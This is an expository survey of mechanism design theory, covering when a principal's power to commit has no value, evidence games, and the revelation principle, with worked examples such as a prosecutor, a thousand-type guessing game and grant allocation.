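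Later papers extended the result from accepting or rejecting to choosing among many actions. Itai Sher (2011) assumed that all types of agent have the same preferences, and that the principal's payoff from each type is a concave function of the agent's payoff. This covers an employer who sets a wage and whose loss is the square of the gap between the wage and the worker's productivity. Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry (2017) replaced concavity with the weaker condition that, whatever the principal believes, her expected payoff has a single peak as the agent's payoff rises. Unlike Sher, they assumed normality and a principal who cannot randomise.

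With many actions, the result needs some restriction on the principal's payoff, though not necessarily one of these. Ben-Porath and colleagues use an example with a thousand types in which commitment is worthless to a principal whose loss is the square of her error, but very valuable to one who gains only from an exact guess.

### The general theorem and its proof

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman have since proved a theorem that covers all these results. Suppose that both players have finitely many pure strategies and may randomise, and that α\* is an optimal mechanism. If the principal is indifferent among all the agent's best replies to α\*, so that

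v(α\*, σ) = V\* for every σ in BR(α\*),

then some equilibrium without commitment also gives her V\*.

The licensing example satisfies the condition. If the regulator licenses everyone, the 20 applicants with judgments may show them or not, and she earns 0.2 either way. The employer's lottery violates the condition, because the employer earns 0.875 if generalists are honest and 0.5 if they lie.

Lipman gives a short proof. It is enough to find a strategy in BR(α\*) to which α\* is a best reply. Those two strategies then form an equilibrium, and by the condition the principal gets V\*.

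To find it, consider a smaller game in which the agent may use only strategies in BR(α\*) and the principal may use any mechanism. This game has an equilibrium, (α̂, σ̂), by John Nash's existence theorem. Suppose that α\* is not a best reply to σ̂. Since α̂ is one,

v(α̂, σ̂) > v(α\*, σ̂) = V\*.

Now let the principal commit to a mixture, α_ε, which uses α̂ with a small probability ε and α\* otherwise. If ε is small enough, σ̂ is a best reply to this mixture even when the agent may use any strategy at all:

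- A pure strategy outside BR(α\*) does worse than σ̂ against α\*. There are finitely many of these strategies, so the smallest of their losses is positive. What the agent could gain against α̂ counts only with weight ε, so for small ε it cannot make up for the loss.
- A strategy inside BR(α\*) does exactly as well as σ̂ against α\*, and no better against α̂, because σ̂ is the agent's equilibrium strategy in the smaller game.

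By committing to the mixture, the principal would therefore get

v(α_ε, σ̂) = (1 − ε)V\* + ε v(α̂, σ̂) > V\*.

This is impossible, since V\* is the most she can get with commitment. So α\* is a best reply to σ̂, and the theorem follows.

In the licensing example, the smaller game lets applicants with judgments show or withhold them. The regulator would refuse any applicant who showed a judgment, so in equilibrium all applicants with judgments withhold them, and licensing everyone is a best reply for the regulator.

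The proof shows that commitment usually helps a principal by letting her choose a mechanism that is not a best reply to the agent's behaviour but pushes him towards behaviour she likes. If she does not care which of his best replies he picks, she has no reason to push him.

The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, which put no limits on what the principal does after messages that nobody sends. In one Nash equilibrium, the regulator would license even an applicant who produced a judgment, which is not sequentially rational. In this example she can switch to refusing such applicants without changing the outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the theorem to sequentially rational principals in general, but need further assumptions about the protocol.

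### Small changes in the rules

The theorem's assumptions are stronger than necessary. Hancart shows that the result still holds when the principal prefers some of the agent's best replies to others, provided that the agent does not switch to one that is bad for her when she changes the rules slightly.

The principal has stable preferred strategies at α\* if, for every mechanism α close enough to α\*, BR(α) contains some σ with v(α\*, σ) = V\*. In other words, after any small enough change in the rules, the agent still has a best reply that would have given the principal her best payoff under the original rules. Hancart proves that commitment has no value in this case, assuming that the sets of mechanisms and strategies are closed, bounded and convex, and that v is continuous, concave in α and linear in σ.

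The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used. For a rule that assigns a set of points to each point, the theorem gives conditions under which some point belongs to its own set. Let A be a small ball of mechanisms around α\*, and let Σ\* be the set of strategies that give the principal V\* at α\*. The proof matches each mechanism α in A with the agent's best replies to it in Σ\*, and stability guarantees that there is at least one. It matches each strategy σ in Σ\* with the principal's best mechanisms within A. Kakutani's theorem then gives a pair (α̂, σ̂) in which each is matched with the other.

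It remains to check that this pair is an equilibrium worth V\*. Since σ̂ is a best reply to α̂, the principal could have committed to α̂ and received v(α̂, σ̂), so v(α̂, σ̂) ≤ V\*. But α\* is also in A and gives her V\* against σ̂, and α̂ does at least as well against σ̂, so v(α̂, σ̂) = V\*.

A mechanism α outside the ball cannot do better either. If it did, then by concavity a small step from α\* towards α would raise her payoff against σ̂ above V\* while keeping her inside the ball, where V\* is the most she can get.

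Stability is awkward to check directly, but Hancart gives an easier test. If the agent has finitely many pure strategies, stability holds if V(α) is continuous at α\*. To see why, suppose stability fails. Then there are mechanisms arbitrarily close to α\* at which all the agent's best replies would give the principal less than V\* under α\*. Since the agent has finitely many pure strategies, one of them must be the principal's favourite best reply infinitely often along a sequence of such mechanisms approaching α\*. Her payoff at those mechanisms approaches what this strategy gives her at α\*, which is less than V\*, so V is not continuous at α\*.

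Informally, V is continuous at the optimum if no small change in the rules makes the agent switch to behaviour that lowers the principal's payoff by a discrete amount. The employer's lottery does not meet this condition. Let p be the probability that someone who says he is a generalist gets no job.

| p | What a generalist does | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | tells the truth | 0.8125 |
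| 0.5 | is indifferent, tells the truth | 0.875 |
| 0.51 | claims to be a specialist | 0.5 |

As in most problems where commitment matters, the principal does best by pushing the agent as far as he will go. Her payoff would drop sharply if she pushed him further.

Hancart also describes a problem that passes this test but falls outside the general theorem. A principal invests in one of two products, and an agent wants her to invest as much as possible in the first and as little as possible in the second. He can train, which doubles his productivity. He is indifferent about training if she invests in the first product and prefers not to train if she invests in the second. At her best mechanism she cares a great deal whether he trains, so she is not indifferent among his best replies. But he strictly prefers not to train only once she has switched to the second product, and around that switch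 she invests almost nothing, so his decision barely affects her payoff. V is therefore continuous, and commitment has no value.

### A principal who has the information

So far the principal has lacked information. A school that grades its students or a prosecutor who presents a case has the information and chooses how much of it to pass on to someone else, who then acts. Commitment here means choosing an experiment before learning the state of the world. An experiment is a rule that fixes the probability of each message in each state.

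*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) uses the example of a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. The probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the prosecutor cannot commit, she always says "guilty", so the judge ignores her and never convicts. If she can commit, she says "guilty" whenever the defendant is guilty and with probability 3/7 when he is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, she says "guilty" about 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so the judge is just willing to convict all 60.

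The prosecutor benefits from commitment, and her best experiment randomises when the defendant is innocent. Kamenica and Lin prove that, with finitely many states and actions, commitment is worthless if and only if some optimal experiment does not randomise. This holds generically, meaning that the exceptions would have probability zero if the payoffs were drawn at random.

For one direction, suppose that an optimal experiment does not randomise, so each message identifies a group of states. Generically, the receiver strictly prefers one action after each message, so a small change in his beliefs does not alter his choice. Now suppose that in some state the sender would prefer the action that follows a different message. She could send that message in this state with a very small probability. The receiver would respond to every message as before, and she would gain, which contradicts the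 optimality of the experiment. Therefore, in every state she already sends the message she likes best, and she would do the same without commitment.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium without commitment that gives the sender as much as her best experiment. Generically, the receiver does not randomise in it, because that would require both players to be indifferent at exactly the same belief, and the sender could then use this to do better. If the sender randomises between two messages in some state, both must lead to the same action, since generically she is not indifferent between two different actions. She can therefore merge the messages and stop randomising.

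The result can save a modeller a good deal of work. To learn whether commitment matters, it is enough to check whether an optimal experiment without randomisation exists. Finding the best experiment is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly, whereas finding the sender's best equilibrium without commitment is hard in general. But the gains from commitment and from randomisation can differ greatly in size. Kamenica and Lin construct problems in which commitment is worth a great deal and randomising almost nothing, and others in which the reverse is true.

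Commitment would still help the prosecutor if she were forbidden to randomise. She could commit to telling the judge the truth, and he would convict 30 defendants instead of none.

A school can randomise without tossing a coin, by letting grades depend on things that don't matter to employers or to its own aims. Kamenica and Lin call this unfair grading, and they infer that a school which gains from binding itself, for example by capping average grades, would do best to grade unfairly. This inference treats the school and its teachers as one party, but a school might also impose a cap because its teachers give high marks to avoid complaints.

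How often is commitment worthless? Kamenica and Lin draw each player's payoff from each action in each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two actions, and the sender simply names the one she prefers. The receiver will comply if, on average over the states where she prefers the first action, he prefers it too, and likewise for the second. Each condition holds with probability 1/2, so both hold with probability 1/4. When they do, the sender gets her favourite action in every state and has no use for commitment. With |A| actions, the same argument gives a share of at least

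1/|A|^|A|,

and the share of problems in which commitment is worthless approaches this figure as the number of states grows. It is 1/27 for three actions and 1/256 for four. So commitment is usually valuable when preferences are arbitrary. Economic problems are not random draws, however, and the licensing example and others like it have a structure that random payoffs almost never have.

Kamenica and Lin note that an earlier condition by Elliot Lipnowski, under which the sender's payoff varies continuously with the receiver's beliefs, holds for a zero share of problems. Hancart's test is much less demanding because it requires continuity only at the optimum. If the optimal experiment does not randomise, the receiver generically has strict preferences after every message the sender uses, so a small change in the experiment changes the sender's payoff only slightly and the test is satisfied.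 The prosecutor's problem fails the test because if she says "guilty" slightly more often about innocent defendants, the judge stops convicting and her 60 convictions fall to none.

### Conditions that a modeller can check in advance

The conditions in these theorems concern the optimal mechanism, so a modeller must apparently solve the problem with commitment before learning that commitment is unnecessary. Lipman reasonably calls the indifference condition "weird" for this reason, but several assumptions about the payoffs alone guarantee it.

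In one such case, there are only two outcomes and no type is indifferent between them. Every best reply then gives each type the highest possible probability of the outcome he prefers, so all best replies lead to the same outcomes and the principal is indifferent among them. This covers any decision to accept or reject, including those Glazer and Rubinstein studied.

With more than two outcomes, all best replies again lead to the same outcomes if each type's payoff always rises or always falls with the principal's action, and some optimal mechanism does not randomise. Every best reply then gives a type the highest action he can get if his payoff rises with the action, and the lowest if it falls. The second condition still refers to the optimal mechanism, but Sher's concavity assumption, which is a condition on payoffs, ensures that it holds.

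Vohra and colleagues describe a third assumption, semi-aligned preferences, from an earlier version of the general theorem. The principal's payoff from each type is a fixed multiple of the agent's payoff, and the multiple may be negative and may differ between types. All of a type's best replies give him the same payoff, so they also give the principal the same payoff. The multiple is −1 in a zero-sum game and 1 when the two sides have identical interests. The employer's payoffs do not satisfy this assumption. She gets 0, −1 and −1/2 from a generalist when he gets 0, 1 and 2, so her payoff is not a fixed multiple of his.

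Vohra and colleagues' own theorem allows the principal's payoff to be any smooth function of the agent's payoff and type, but it requires two conditions. First, she must be able to cut down the optimal menu until each type strictly prefers his own contract to the others that remain, without changing any type's payoff. Second, whenever some change would improve her payoff, a small change must improve it too. With two types the first condition always holds, because if one type is indifferent between the two contracts, she can offer both types only the other type's contract.

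### Several agents

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) gives conditions on payoffs under which commitment is worth nothing, whatever the number of agents. In its simplest problem, a state government will build one hospital and several cities want it. Each city knows how much good the hospital would do there and may have evidence about it. The government wants to build where the hospital would do the most good, and no money changes hands.

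Suppose that the government cannot commit. Being able to commit would gain it nothing from a city whose need is already known in equilibrium. If a city instead looks like others whose average need is lower than its own, both the city and the government would like it to stand out, so it must lack the evidence to do so, and commitment does not create evidence. If its need is lower than the average of the cities it looks like, it may be hiding evidence. The government could obtain this evidence only by offering the city a better chance of the hospital, which would defeat the purpose, as it would for the regulator.

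The theorem covers agents with simple type dependence, meaning all types of an agent are indifferent between the same outcomes, though some types may rank the outcomes in the opposite order from others. Residents voting on a clinic they must all pay for are an example, since some want it and some do not. The principal's payoff is a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, with weights that depend on their types, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. The agents' types are independent, and each agent can show all his evidence at once. Under these assumptions, some optimal mechanism does not randomise, and some equilibrium without commitment gives the same outcome as that mechanism for every combination of types.

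The proof starts with two types of a city that have the same chance of getting the hospital under the optimal mechanism. The government can replace their separate treatments with the average of the two without changing either type's chance or its own payoff, so it never needs to tell such types apart. In equilibrium it learns enough to tell apart types with different chances. If it could use this information to improve on the optimal mechanism, it could have committed to a mixture of the optimal mechanism and a small amount of the improvement, as in the proof of the general theorem. The mixture would still be incentive compatible and would give the government a higher payoff than the optimum, which is impossible.

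The equilibrium is easy to compute because it splits into one small game for each city, in which the government estimates the city's need and the city tries to make the estimate as high as possible. Each city uses the strategy from its own small game, and the government picks the city with the highest estimate. If each city can prove either its exact need or nothing, the government favours one city unless another proves a greater need. Each city's strategy is its best reply whatever the other cities do, so the city needs no beliefs about them.

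The direct mechanism and the equilibrium lead to the same outcomes, but cities and the government behave differently in each. In the direct mechanism, cities reveal everything, and the government has promised to ignore some of it. In the equilibrium, cities hide the unfavourable evidence, and the government draws its own conclusions.

The result would not hold if the agent's types had different indifference curves. It fails for the monopolist for this reason, since her high-type buyer is indifferent between two versions when her low-type buyer is not. Hancart gives a counterexample showing that commitment can be valuable in a problem with evidence if the agent's types differ in this way.

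### When the evidence is costly

The assumption that producing evidence does not lower the agent's payoff also matters. *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) studies agents who must first generate their evidence, such as an entrepreneur who runs tests on a prototype without knowing how they will turn out. A principal who can only accept or reject still does not need commitment. But the agent's payoff depends only on his type and her decision, so running the tests does not lower it.

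Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, considers an agent who can influence his own type at a cost, for instance by putting work into a proposal before submitting it. The principal can only accept or reject, and the agent always wants her to accept. Without commitment, she typically does no better than she would with no information. Commitment can make her strictly better off, and her best mechanism sometimes rejects good proposals and sometimes accepts bad ones. The argument about two outcomes fails because the agent cares about his costs as well as the decision. He may be indifferent between working hard for a good chance of acceptance and doing nothing for a poor chance, while the principal strongly prefers that he work.

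Commitment also has value when the principal must pay to check the agent's report. If the threat of a check keeps everyone honest, she learns nothing new by checking. A tax authority that could not commit to auditing would therefore skip the audits to save money, and taxpayers who expected this would stop filing honest returns.

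## How the principal's best reply narrows the search

Results on when commitment has no value also help a modeller who is sure that the principal can commit. In general, the modeller has to consider every mechanism, paired with the agent's best replies to it. Hancart remarks that there are fewer strategies to consider if the modeller knows that the principal best-replies to the agent. When commitment has no value, the modeller can discard every pair in which the principal would rather do something else, because the best remaining pair still gives the principal as much as she could get by committing.

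### A thousand types and one unknown number

Lipman gives an example in which this leaves very little to search for. The agent's type is a whole number from 1 to 1000. Type 1000 has probability 2/1001 and every other type has probability 1/1001. Type 1000 has no evidence and can only stay silent, while any other type can either prove his type or stay silent. The principal then chooses an action, which can be any number that is at least zero. The agent wants the action to be as high as possible, and the principal loses the square of the difference between the action and the type. She could be an employer who wants to pay a worker exactly what he produces.

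The agent has 2⁹⁹⁹ pure strategies, a number with 301 digits, because each of 999 types can either prove his type or stay silent. A pure strategy for the principal consists of 1000 numbers, one action for each possible proof and one for silence.

If the principal best-replies, she chooses 400 after a proof that the type is 400, and likewise for every other proof. This leaves only x, the action after silence. The agent's behaviour follows from x, because types below x stay silent and types above x prove themselves. The best reply to silence is the average of the silent types. If types 1 to n stay silent along with type 1000, the average is

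x = (n(n + 1)/2 + 2000)/(n + 2).

The value of x has to lie between n and n + 1, so that type n prefers silence and type n + 1 prefers proof. This happens only at n = 61, where x is 3891/63, or about 61.76.

A principal who can commit also has only one number to choose. If she promises x after silence, every type can get at least x, so the best she can do is to give type t the larger of t and x. Lotteries would not help her, because replacing a lottery by its average leaves the agent's payoff unchanged and reduces her expected loss. That loss is

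L(x) = [2(1000 − x)² + Σ(x − t)²]/1001,

where the sum runs over the types t below x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

2(1000 − x) = Σ(x − t),

which is the condition that x is the average of the silent types. The loss is convex in x, so 61.76 is the only solution.

| Action after silence | Types with proof who stay silent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,998 |
| 30 | 1 to 29 | 1,888 |
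| 61.76 | 1 to 61 | 1,835 |
| 100 | 1 to 99 | 1,946 |
| 501 | 1 to 500 | 42,248 |

The last row shows what happens if the principal promises to draw no conclusion from silence and gives a silent agent the average of all the types. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, apply this reasoning to the right to remain silent, under which American courts may not hold a defendant's silence against him. In their model, a court gains nothing by binding itself in this way, so they conclude that the law should allow adverse inferences. The model leaves out other reasons for the rule, such as protecting suspects from pressure to talk.

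The best-reply assumption needs little defence in share markets, since competing buyers pay what they expect a firm to be worth. Hyun Song Shin used it in 2003 to study how managers disclose news. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, depending on whether its project succeeds. At each of two dates the manager has an even chance of receiving proof of the result. He discloses a success at once and never discloses a failure. The price starts at 70 and falls to 60 if he says nothing at the first date, because he may be hiding a failure. A disclosed success then raises the price by 30 at the first date or by 40 at the second. If the law forced him to disclose everything, silence would not move the price, and a success would raise it by 30 at either date. According to Lipman, Shin showed that the data fit strategic disclosure better.

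### When only an exact guess counts

Now suppose that the principal gets 1 if her action equals the agent's type and 0 otherwise, with everything else in the thousand-type example unchanged. Her best reply to a proof is still to choose the proven type. After silence, type 1000 is the most likely, since he was twice as likely as any other type to begin with and is always silent, so she chooses 1000. No type can do better by proving anything, so they all stay silent, and she is right with probability 2/1001.

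If the principal can commit, she can promise to choose 0 after silence. Every type with proof then shows it, and she is right with probability 999/1001, or 0.9980. She could do slightly better with a small lottery. After silence she would choose 1000, and after a proof of type t she would choose t with probability 0.999 and a million otherwise. The chance of a million is worth 1000 to the agent, so he still prefers to prove his type, and she is right with probability 0.9990.

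A modeller who required the principal to play a best reply here would understate her payoff by a factor of about 500. Under squared-error loss, if she raises the action after silence slightly above t, type t stops proving himself and receives an action that is slightly too high, which barely lowers her payoff. When only an exact guess counts, she loses her whole payoff from him.

### One outcome in two languages

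With evidence of this kind, a modeller can instead use the revelation principle and assume that every type reports truthfully and shows all his evidence. In the squared-error example, type 30 then proves that he is 30 and gets 61.76, because the principal has promised it. This is not a best reply, since she would rather choose 30 once she has seen the proof. Her reply to type 1000 is not a best reply either. She knows who he is because he is the only silent type, but she still chooses 61.76.

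In the equilibrium version, type 30 stays silent and gets 61.76, which is her best reply to silence.

| Type | Direct version | Best reply to what she then knows | Equilibrium version | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | proves he is 30 | 30 | stays silent | 61.76 |
| 500 | proves he is 500 | 500 | proves he is 500 | 500 |
| 1000 | stays silent | 1000 | stays silent | 61.76 |

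The two restrictions describe the same outcome in different ways, but no pair of strategies satisfies both. If every type except 1000 proved itself, silence would reveal type 1000, and a principal who best-replied would choose 1000. Every other type would then stay silent. A modeller who imposed both restrictions would therefore wrongly conclude that the problem had no solution.

Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the principal can also commit to her equilibrium strategy. The resulting mechanism has the same outcome as the direct one, but the agent does not reveal everything.

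For problems like this one, in which all types want a higher action and the principal's payoff has a single peak, Hart and colleagues give formulas for translating between the versions. Let π(t) be the action that type t gets in the direct version, and v(t) the action the principal would choose if she knew his type. In the equilibrium that matches the optimal mechanism, she answers the full evidence of type t with

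ρ(t) = the smaller of π(t) and v(t).

π(t) is the highest ρ(s) among the types s whose evidence type t can show. Type 30 can prove his type and earn the smaller of 61.76 and 30, which is 30, or stay silent and earn the smaller of 61.76 and 1000, which is 61.76. He therefore gets 61.76.

The modeller can solve whichever version is easier. The equilibrium version has one unknown. The direct version has no strategies for the agent, but it has 1000 unknown actions and 999 constraints, each requiring that a type with proof get at least as much as type 1000.

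### Pretences that the modeller can ignore

Best replies can also shorten the list of the agent's strategies. Hart and colleagues proved that, in the equilibrium that matches the optimal mechanism, no type pretends to be a type worth less than he is. The modeller can leave out such pretences without changing the equilibrium or the optimal mechanism.

In one of their examples, a dean sets a professor's salary as close as she can to his market value. He may have a letter accepting one of his papers, a letter rejecting another, both or neither, and he can hide any letter he has.

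| Letters he has | Probability | Value | Types he could pretend to be | Pretences left to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 20% | 102 | no letters | none |
| None | 50% | 60 | none | none |
| Both | 5% | 42 | any of the others | acceptance only, no letters |
| Rejection only | 25% | 30 | no letters | no letters |

Counting honesty as an option, the professor has 2 × 1 × 4 × 2 = 16 pure strategies, and leaving out the pointless pretences reduces these to 1 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. Only one of the six remains once we take the dean's best reply into account. A professor with only a rejection would get 30 by showing it, so he hides it. A professor with both letters hides the rejection, because showing the acceptance alone earns him at least 90, the average value of the types who show it alone if he does. The dean therefore pays 90 for an acceptance and 50 for no letters. The best salary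 policy she could commit to would pay each type the same as it gets here.

### Choosing between two candidates

With several agents, a mechanism has to specify an outcome for every combination of claims and evidence, so narrowing the search to the principal's best replies saves even more work. Suppose a manager has one post to fill and cannot use money. Two candidates, Adam and Ben, both want the post. Their values to her are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Adam has proof of his value with probability 1/2, and Ben with probability 3/4.

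As with the cities that wanted a hospital, each candidate tries to raise the manager's estimate of him, and she appoints the one with the higher estimate. She needs to work out only what to think of a candidate who shows nothing. Let q be the probability that he has proof and s her estimate if he is silent. A silent candidate either has no proof, in which case his value averages 1/2, or has proof of a value below s, in which case it averages s/2. The estimate is correct if

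s = [(1 − q)/2 + qs²/2] / [(1 − q) + qs],

which gives

s = √(1 − q)/(1 + √(1 − q)).

After silence, the estimate is 0.414 for Adam and 0.333 for Ben. It is lower for Ben because he is more likely to be hiding something.

The post therefore goes to Adam unless Ben proves a value above 0.414, in which case it goes to whoever proves the higher value. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a favoured-agent mechanism and show that it is optimal even for a principal who can commit. The manager expects a value of 0.604, compared with 0.5 if she chose blindly and 0.667 if she could see both values.

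The estimates do not depend on what the manager has to allocate, so she can reuse them for a different problem. If she had two posts and a third candidate who had proof with probability 8/9, the estimate for him after silence would be 0.25. She would appoint the two candidates with the highest estimates.

### Borrowing an equilibrium to design a mechanism that needs commitment

The same calculation can help even when the principal needs commitment. Suppose neither candidate has proof, but the manager can check a claim at cost c. Like the tax authority with its audits, she will check honest claims only if she has committed to doing so.

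Ben-Porath and colleagues solve this problem by turning it into a problem with evidence. Each candidate's lowest type gets the post least often, so if that type has no reason to exaggerate, no other type does. To deter the lowest type, the manager must check each higher claim with a probability equal to the extra chance of the post that the claim brings. Each extra appointment of a higher type therefore costs her c. Her optimisation problem is then the same as if every type except the lowest had proof. In that equivalent problem, every value is reduced by c, and the lowest type's value is then raised to compensate for the appointments that need no check.

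The modeller can find the equilibrium of the evidence problem and translate the answer back. If both values are uniform on [0,1], the threshold is √(2c), which is 0.4 when c = 0.08. The favoured candidate gets the post unchecked unless his rival claims more than 0.4. In that case, the manager checks the higher of the two claims and appoints that candidate if the claim is true. She plays a best reply only in the evidence problem, which is purely a method of calculation.

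### What it costs to impose a best reply wrongly

The power to commit cannot hurt a principal, so a modeller who wrongly requires her to play a best reply never overstates her payoff. The modeller may understate it, however, and may also get the agent's behaviour wrong.

We can describe Hancart's example of this, which involves evidence, as a choice of grant. A funder gives an applicant a small, medium or large grant. The applicant is type A with probability 0.4 and type B with probability 0.6, and only type B can prove his type. The table lists the funder's payoff first.

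| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Type B | 1, 0 | −0.1, 0.7 | −1, 1 |

Suppose the funder best-replies. She gives a small grant to anyone who proves he is type B, so a type B will offer proof only if silence is also certain to bring a small grant. In any equilibrium, she therefore gives everyone the same grant. That grant is medium, because it earns her 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.54 on average, while a small or large one would earn her 1.4.

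If the principal can commit, she offers a medium grant for proof of type B. An applicant who shows nothing gets a large grant with probability 0.7 and a small one with probability 0.3. Type B expects a payoff of 0.7 either way, so he is willing to show his proof. The principal earns 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 from type A and −0.1 from type B, for an average of 1.58.

The lottery works because the two types feel differently about risk. Type A cares only about the average size of the grant, and the lottery gives him more on average than a medium grant. Type B would rather have the medium grant than a lottery with the same average, so the funder can use the lottery to deter him from staying silent without hurting type A. She could not do this without commitment, because she would know that an applicant who showed nothing was type A and would give him a large grant for certain.

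Although 1.54 and 1.58 are close, the predictions are quite different. A modeller who imposed a best reply would predict that nobody shows evidence and everyone gets a medium grant. With commitment, every type B applicant shows his evidence, and type A faces a lottery. As with the employer's lottery, going slightly further lowers the payoff. If the funder raises the chance of a large grant from 0.70 to 0.71, type B stops showing his evidence and her payoff falls to 1.40.

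The loss can be much larger. In another example from Hart and colleagues, the professor is equally likely to have no letters and a value of 60, or a rejection letter and a value of 30. With no letters, he wants as much pay as possible. With the rejection letter, he wants a salary as close to 50 as possible, because higher pay would bring duties he dislikes. A dean who best-replies would pay 30 to anyone who showed a rejection, so nobody shows one, and she pays everyone 45, which is 15 away from the professor's value in both cases. If she can commit, she can pay 35 for a rejection letter and 65 for no letters. Both salaries are 15 away from 50, so the professor is willing to show his rejection, and the salary he gets is only 5 away from his value in either case.

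Best replies can also mislead when the agent makes a hidden choice before any evidence appears. In an example that Ben-Porath and colleagues take from their earlier work, a manager chooses between a safe project that makes his firm worth 4 and a risky one that makes it worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. He wants the highest short-run share price, and he may later receive proof of the result, which he can disclose or hide.

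If buyers expect him to choose the safe project, they will pay 4 when he says nothing. He would then do better with the risky project, because he can disclose a 6 and hide a 0. Suppose he receives proof with probability 1/4. In equilibrium he chooses the risky project, the price after silence is about 2.57, and the firm is worth 3 on average. If buyers could commit to paying less than 2 for a silent firm, he would choose the safe project and the firm would be worth 4. But buyers would then know that a silent firm was worth 4, so paying less than 2 would not be a best reply.

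## Which equilibrium the agents play

The revelation principle preserves one equilibrium of the original mechanism, but the direct mechanism may have others that the original lacked. Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complained that people often misread the principle. Incentive compatibility is necessary for a mechanism to deliver an outcome but not sufficient, because truth-telling is not always the most plausible equilibrium.

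Even the second-price auction has an equilibrium that is bad for the seller. Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform on [0,1], and bidder 1 always bids 1 while bidder 2 always bids 0. Bidder 1 wins and pays nothing. Bidder 2 could win only by paying 1, so he has no reason to change his bid. The seller earns 0, instead of the 1/3 she would expect from honest bidding. This equilibrium is fragile, because honest bidding is a dominant strategy and would earn bidder 2 more if bidder 1 ever bid below bidder 2's value. The principal cannot use this argument to dismiss a bad equilibrium when honesty is only a best reply to the honesty of others.

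### Full implementation

A mechanism partially implements a goal if at least one of its equilibria achieves the goal, and fully implements it if all of them do. The revelation principle concerns only partial implementation.

Yan (2024), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, gives the example of a board that consults two analysts, each of whom has privately seen a sign of high or low demand. The board pays them only if their reports agree. Suppose each sign is equally likely to be high or low, and the two match 80 per cent of the time. If one analyst is honest, the other has a 0.8 probability of being paid for an honest report and 0.2 for a lie, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always say "high", they get paid every time.

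In the direct mechanism, no agent can report that the analysts are colluding. The board could make this possible by offering its compliance officer a bet that wins him 1 if the senior analyst reports "high" and loses him 2 otherwise. If the analysts are honest, he expects to lose 0.5 and declines. If they always say "high", he gains by accepting, so there is no equilibrium in which they do this and he declines. The board must also make sure that no bad equilibrium remains in which he accepts. Matthew Jackson showed in 1991 when this method works for three or more agents with enough conflict of interest. Besides incentive compatibility, it requires that for every harmful pattern of lying, some agent has an objection that would benefit him if the others were lying in that way but not if they were honest.

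The analysts could also both report the opposite of what they saw. "High" then still comes up half the time, so the officer's bet cannot detect the lie. Yan's solution gives someone else a rough clue. If the chief executive has a hunch that matches the senior analyst's sign 70 per cent of the time, she will accept an even bet that his report contradicts her hunch if he is lying, but not if he is telling the truth. In Yan's own version, the chief executive proposes swapping two of the board's decisions instead of betting money. Such clues never help with partial implementation, because truth must then be a best reply after every possible clue, not just on average.

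### A principle for optimists

A principal who does not insist on full implementation can hope that the agents will play her favourite equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if she values each mechanism by the equilibrium she likes best.

In the simplest version of Whitmeyer's example, two agents each have type 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Each reports a type, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent wants to do what the other does, whether that is telling the truth or lying. The table lists the two agents' payoffs and then the principal's.

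| | Agent 2 tells the truth | Agent 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 tells the truth | 0, 0, 4 | −1, −1, 1 |
| Agent 1 lies | −1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |

The principal gets 4 if both tell the truth and 2 if both lie, and both are equilibria. In a third equilibrium each agent lies half the time, and she gets

¼ × 4 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.

In any other equilibrium, such as one in which both agents always report 0, each agent also lies half the time on average, so she gets 2 as well.

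Now add a third message, C, with outcomes that give an agent the following payoffs.

| | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sends C | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Sending C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so neither agent lies. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth is better than sending C. Truth-telling is therefore the only equilibrium, and the principal gets 4, although neither agent sends C.

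No direct mechanism can copy this. For each of the four pairs of types, a different outcome is the only one that gives the principal 4. Two agents with two reports each can produce only four pairs of reports, and all four are needed to give her 4, so none is left for the outcomes that make C attractive. Any direct mechanism that can give her 4 is therefore the original one, perhaps relabelled, and it also has equilibria that give her 2. Direct mechanisms that can give her nearly 4 also have equilibria that give her about 2.

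A principal who values a mechanism at the average of its best and worst equilibrium payoffs would value the direct mechanism at 3 and the one with C at 4. Whitmeyer assumes only that her valuation lies between the worst and best payoffs and changes smoothly with them. If her valuation is ever below the best payoff, there is some environment in which she does worse by restricting herself to direct mechanisms. The agents in this example care about each other's honesty, but the theorem also holds when types are independent and values are private, so that each agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and his own type.

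### Removing bad equilibria with money

If the principal can move money freely, she often doesn't need to assume that the agents will play the equilibrium she prefers. Whitmeyer shows that, with private values, independent types and payoffs linear in money, she can use a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truth-telling and come as close as she likes to her payoff in any equilibrium of any mechanism.

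She does this by making the agents bet against each other. Suppose two agents each have a high or a low type with equal probability, and each strictly prefers to report honestly in the original mechanism when the other does. She then adds a side bet. If their reports match, agent 2 pays 100 to agent 1, and if they differ, agent 1 pays 100 to agent 2. An agent facing an honest opponent wins half the time whatever he reports, so the bet is worth nothing on average and honesty remains an equilibrium.

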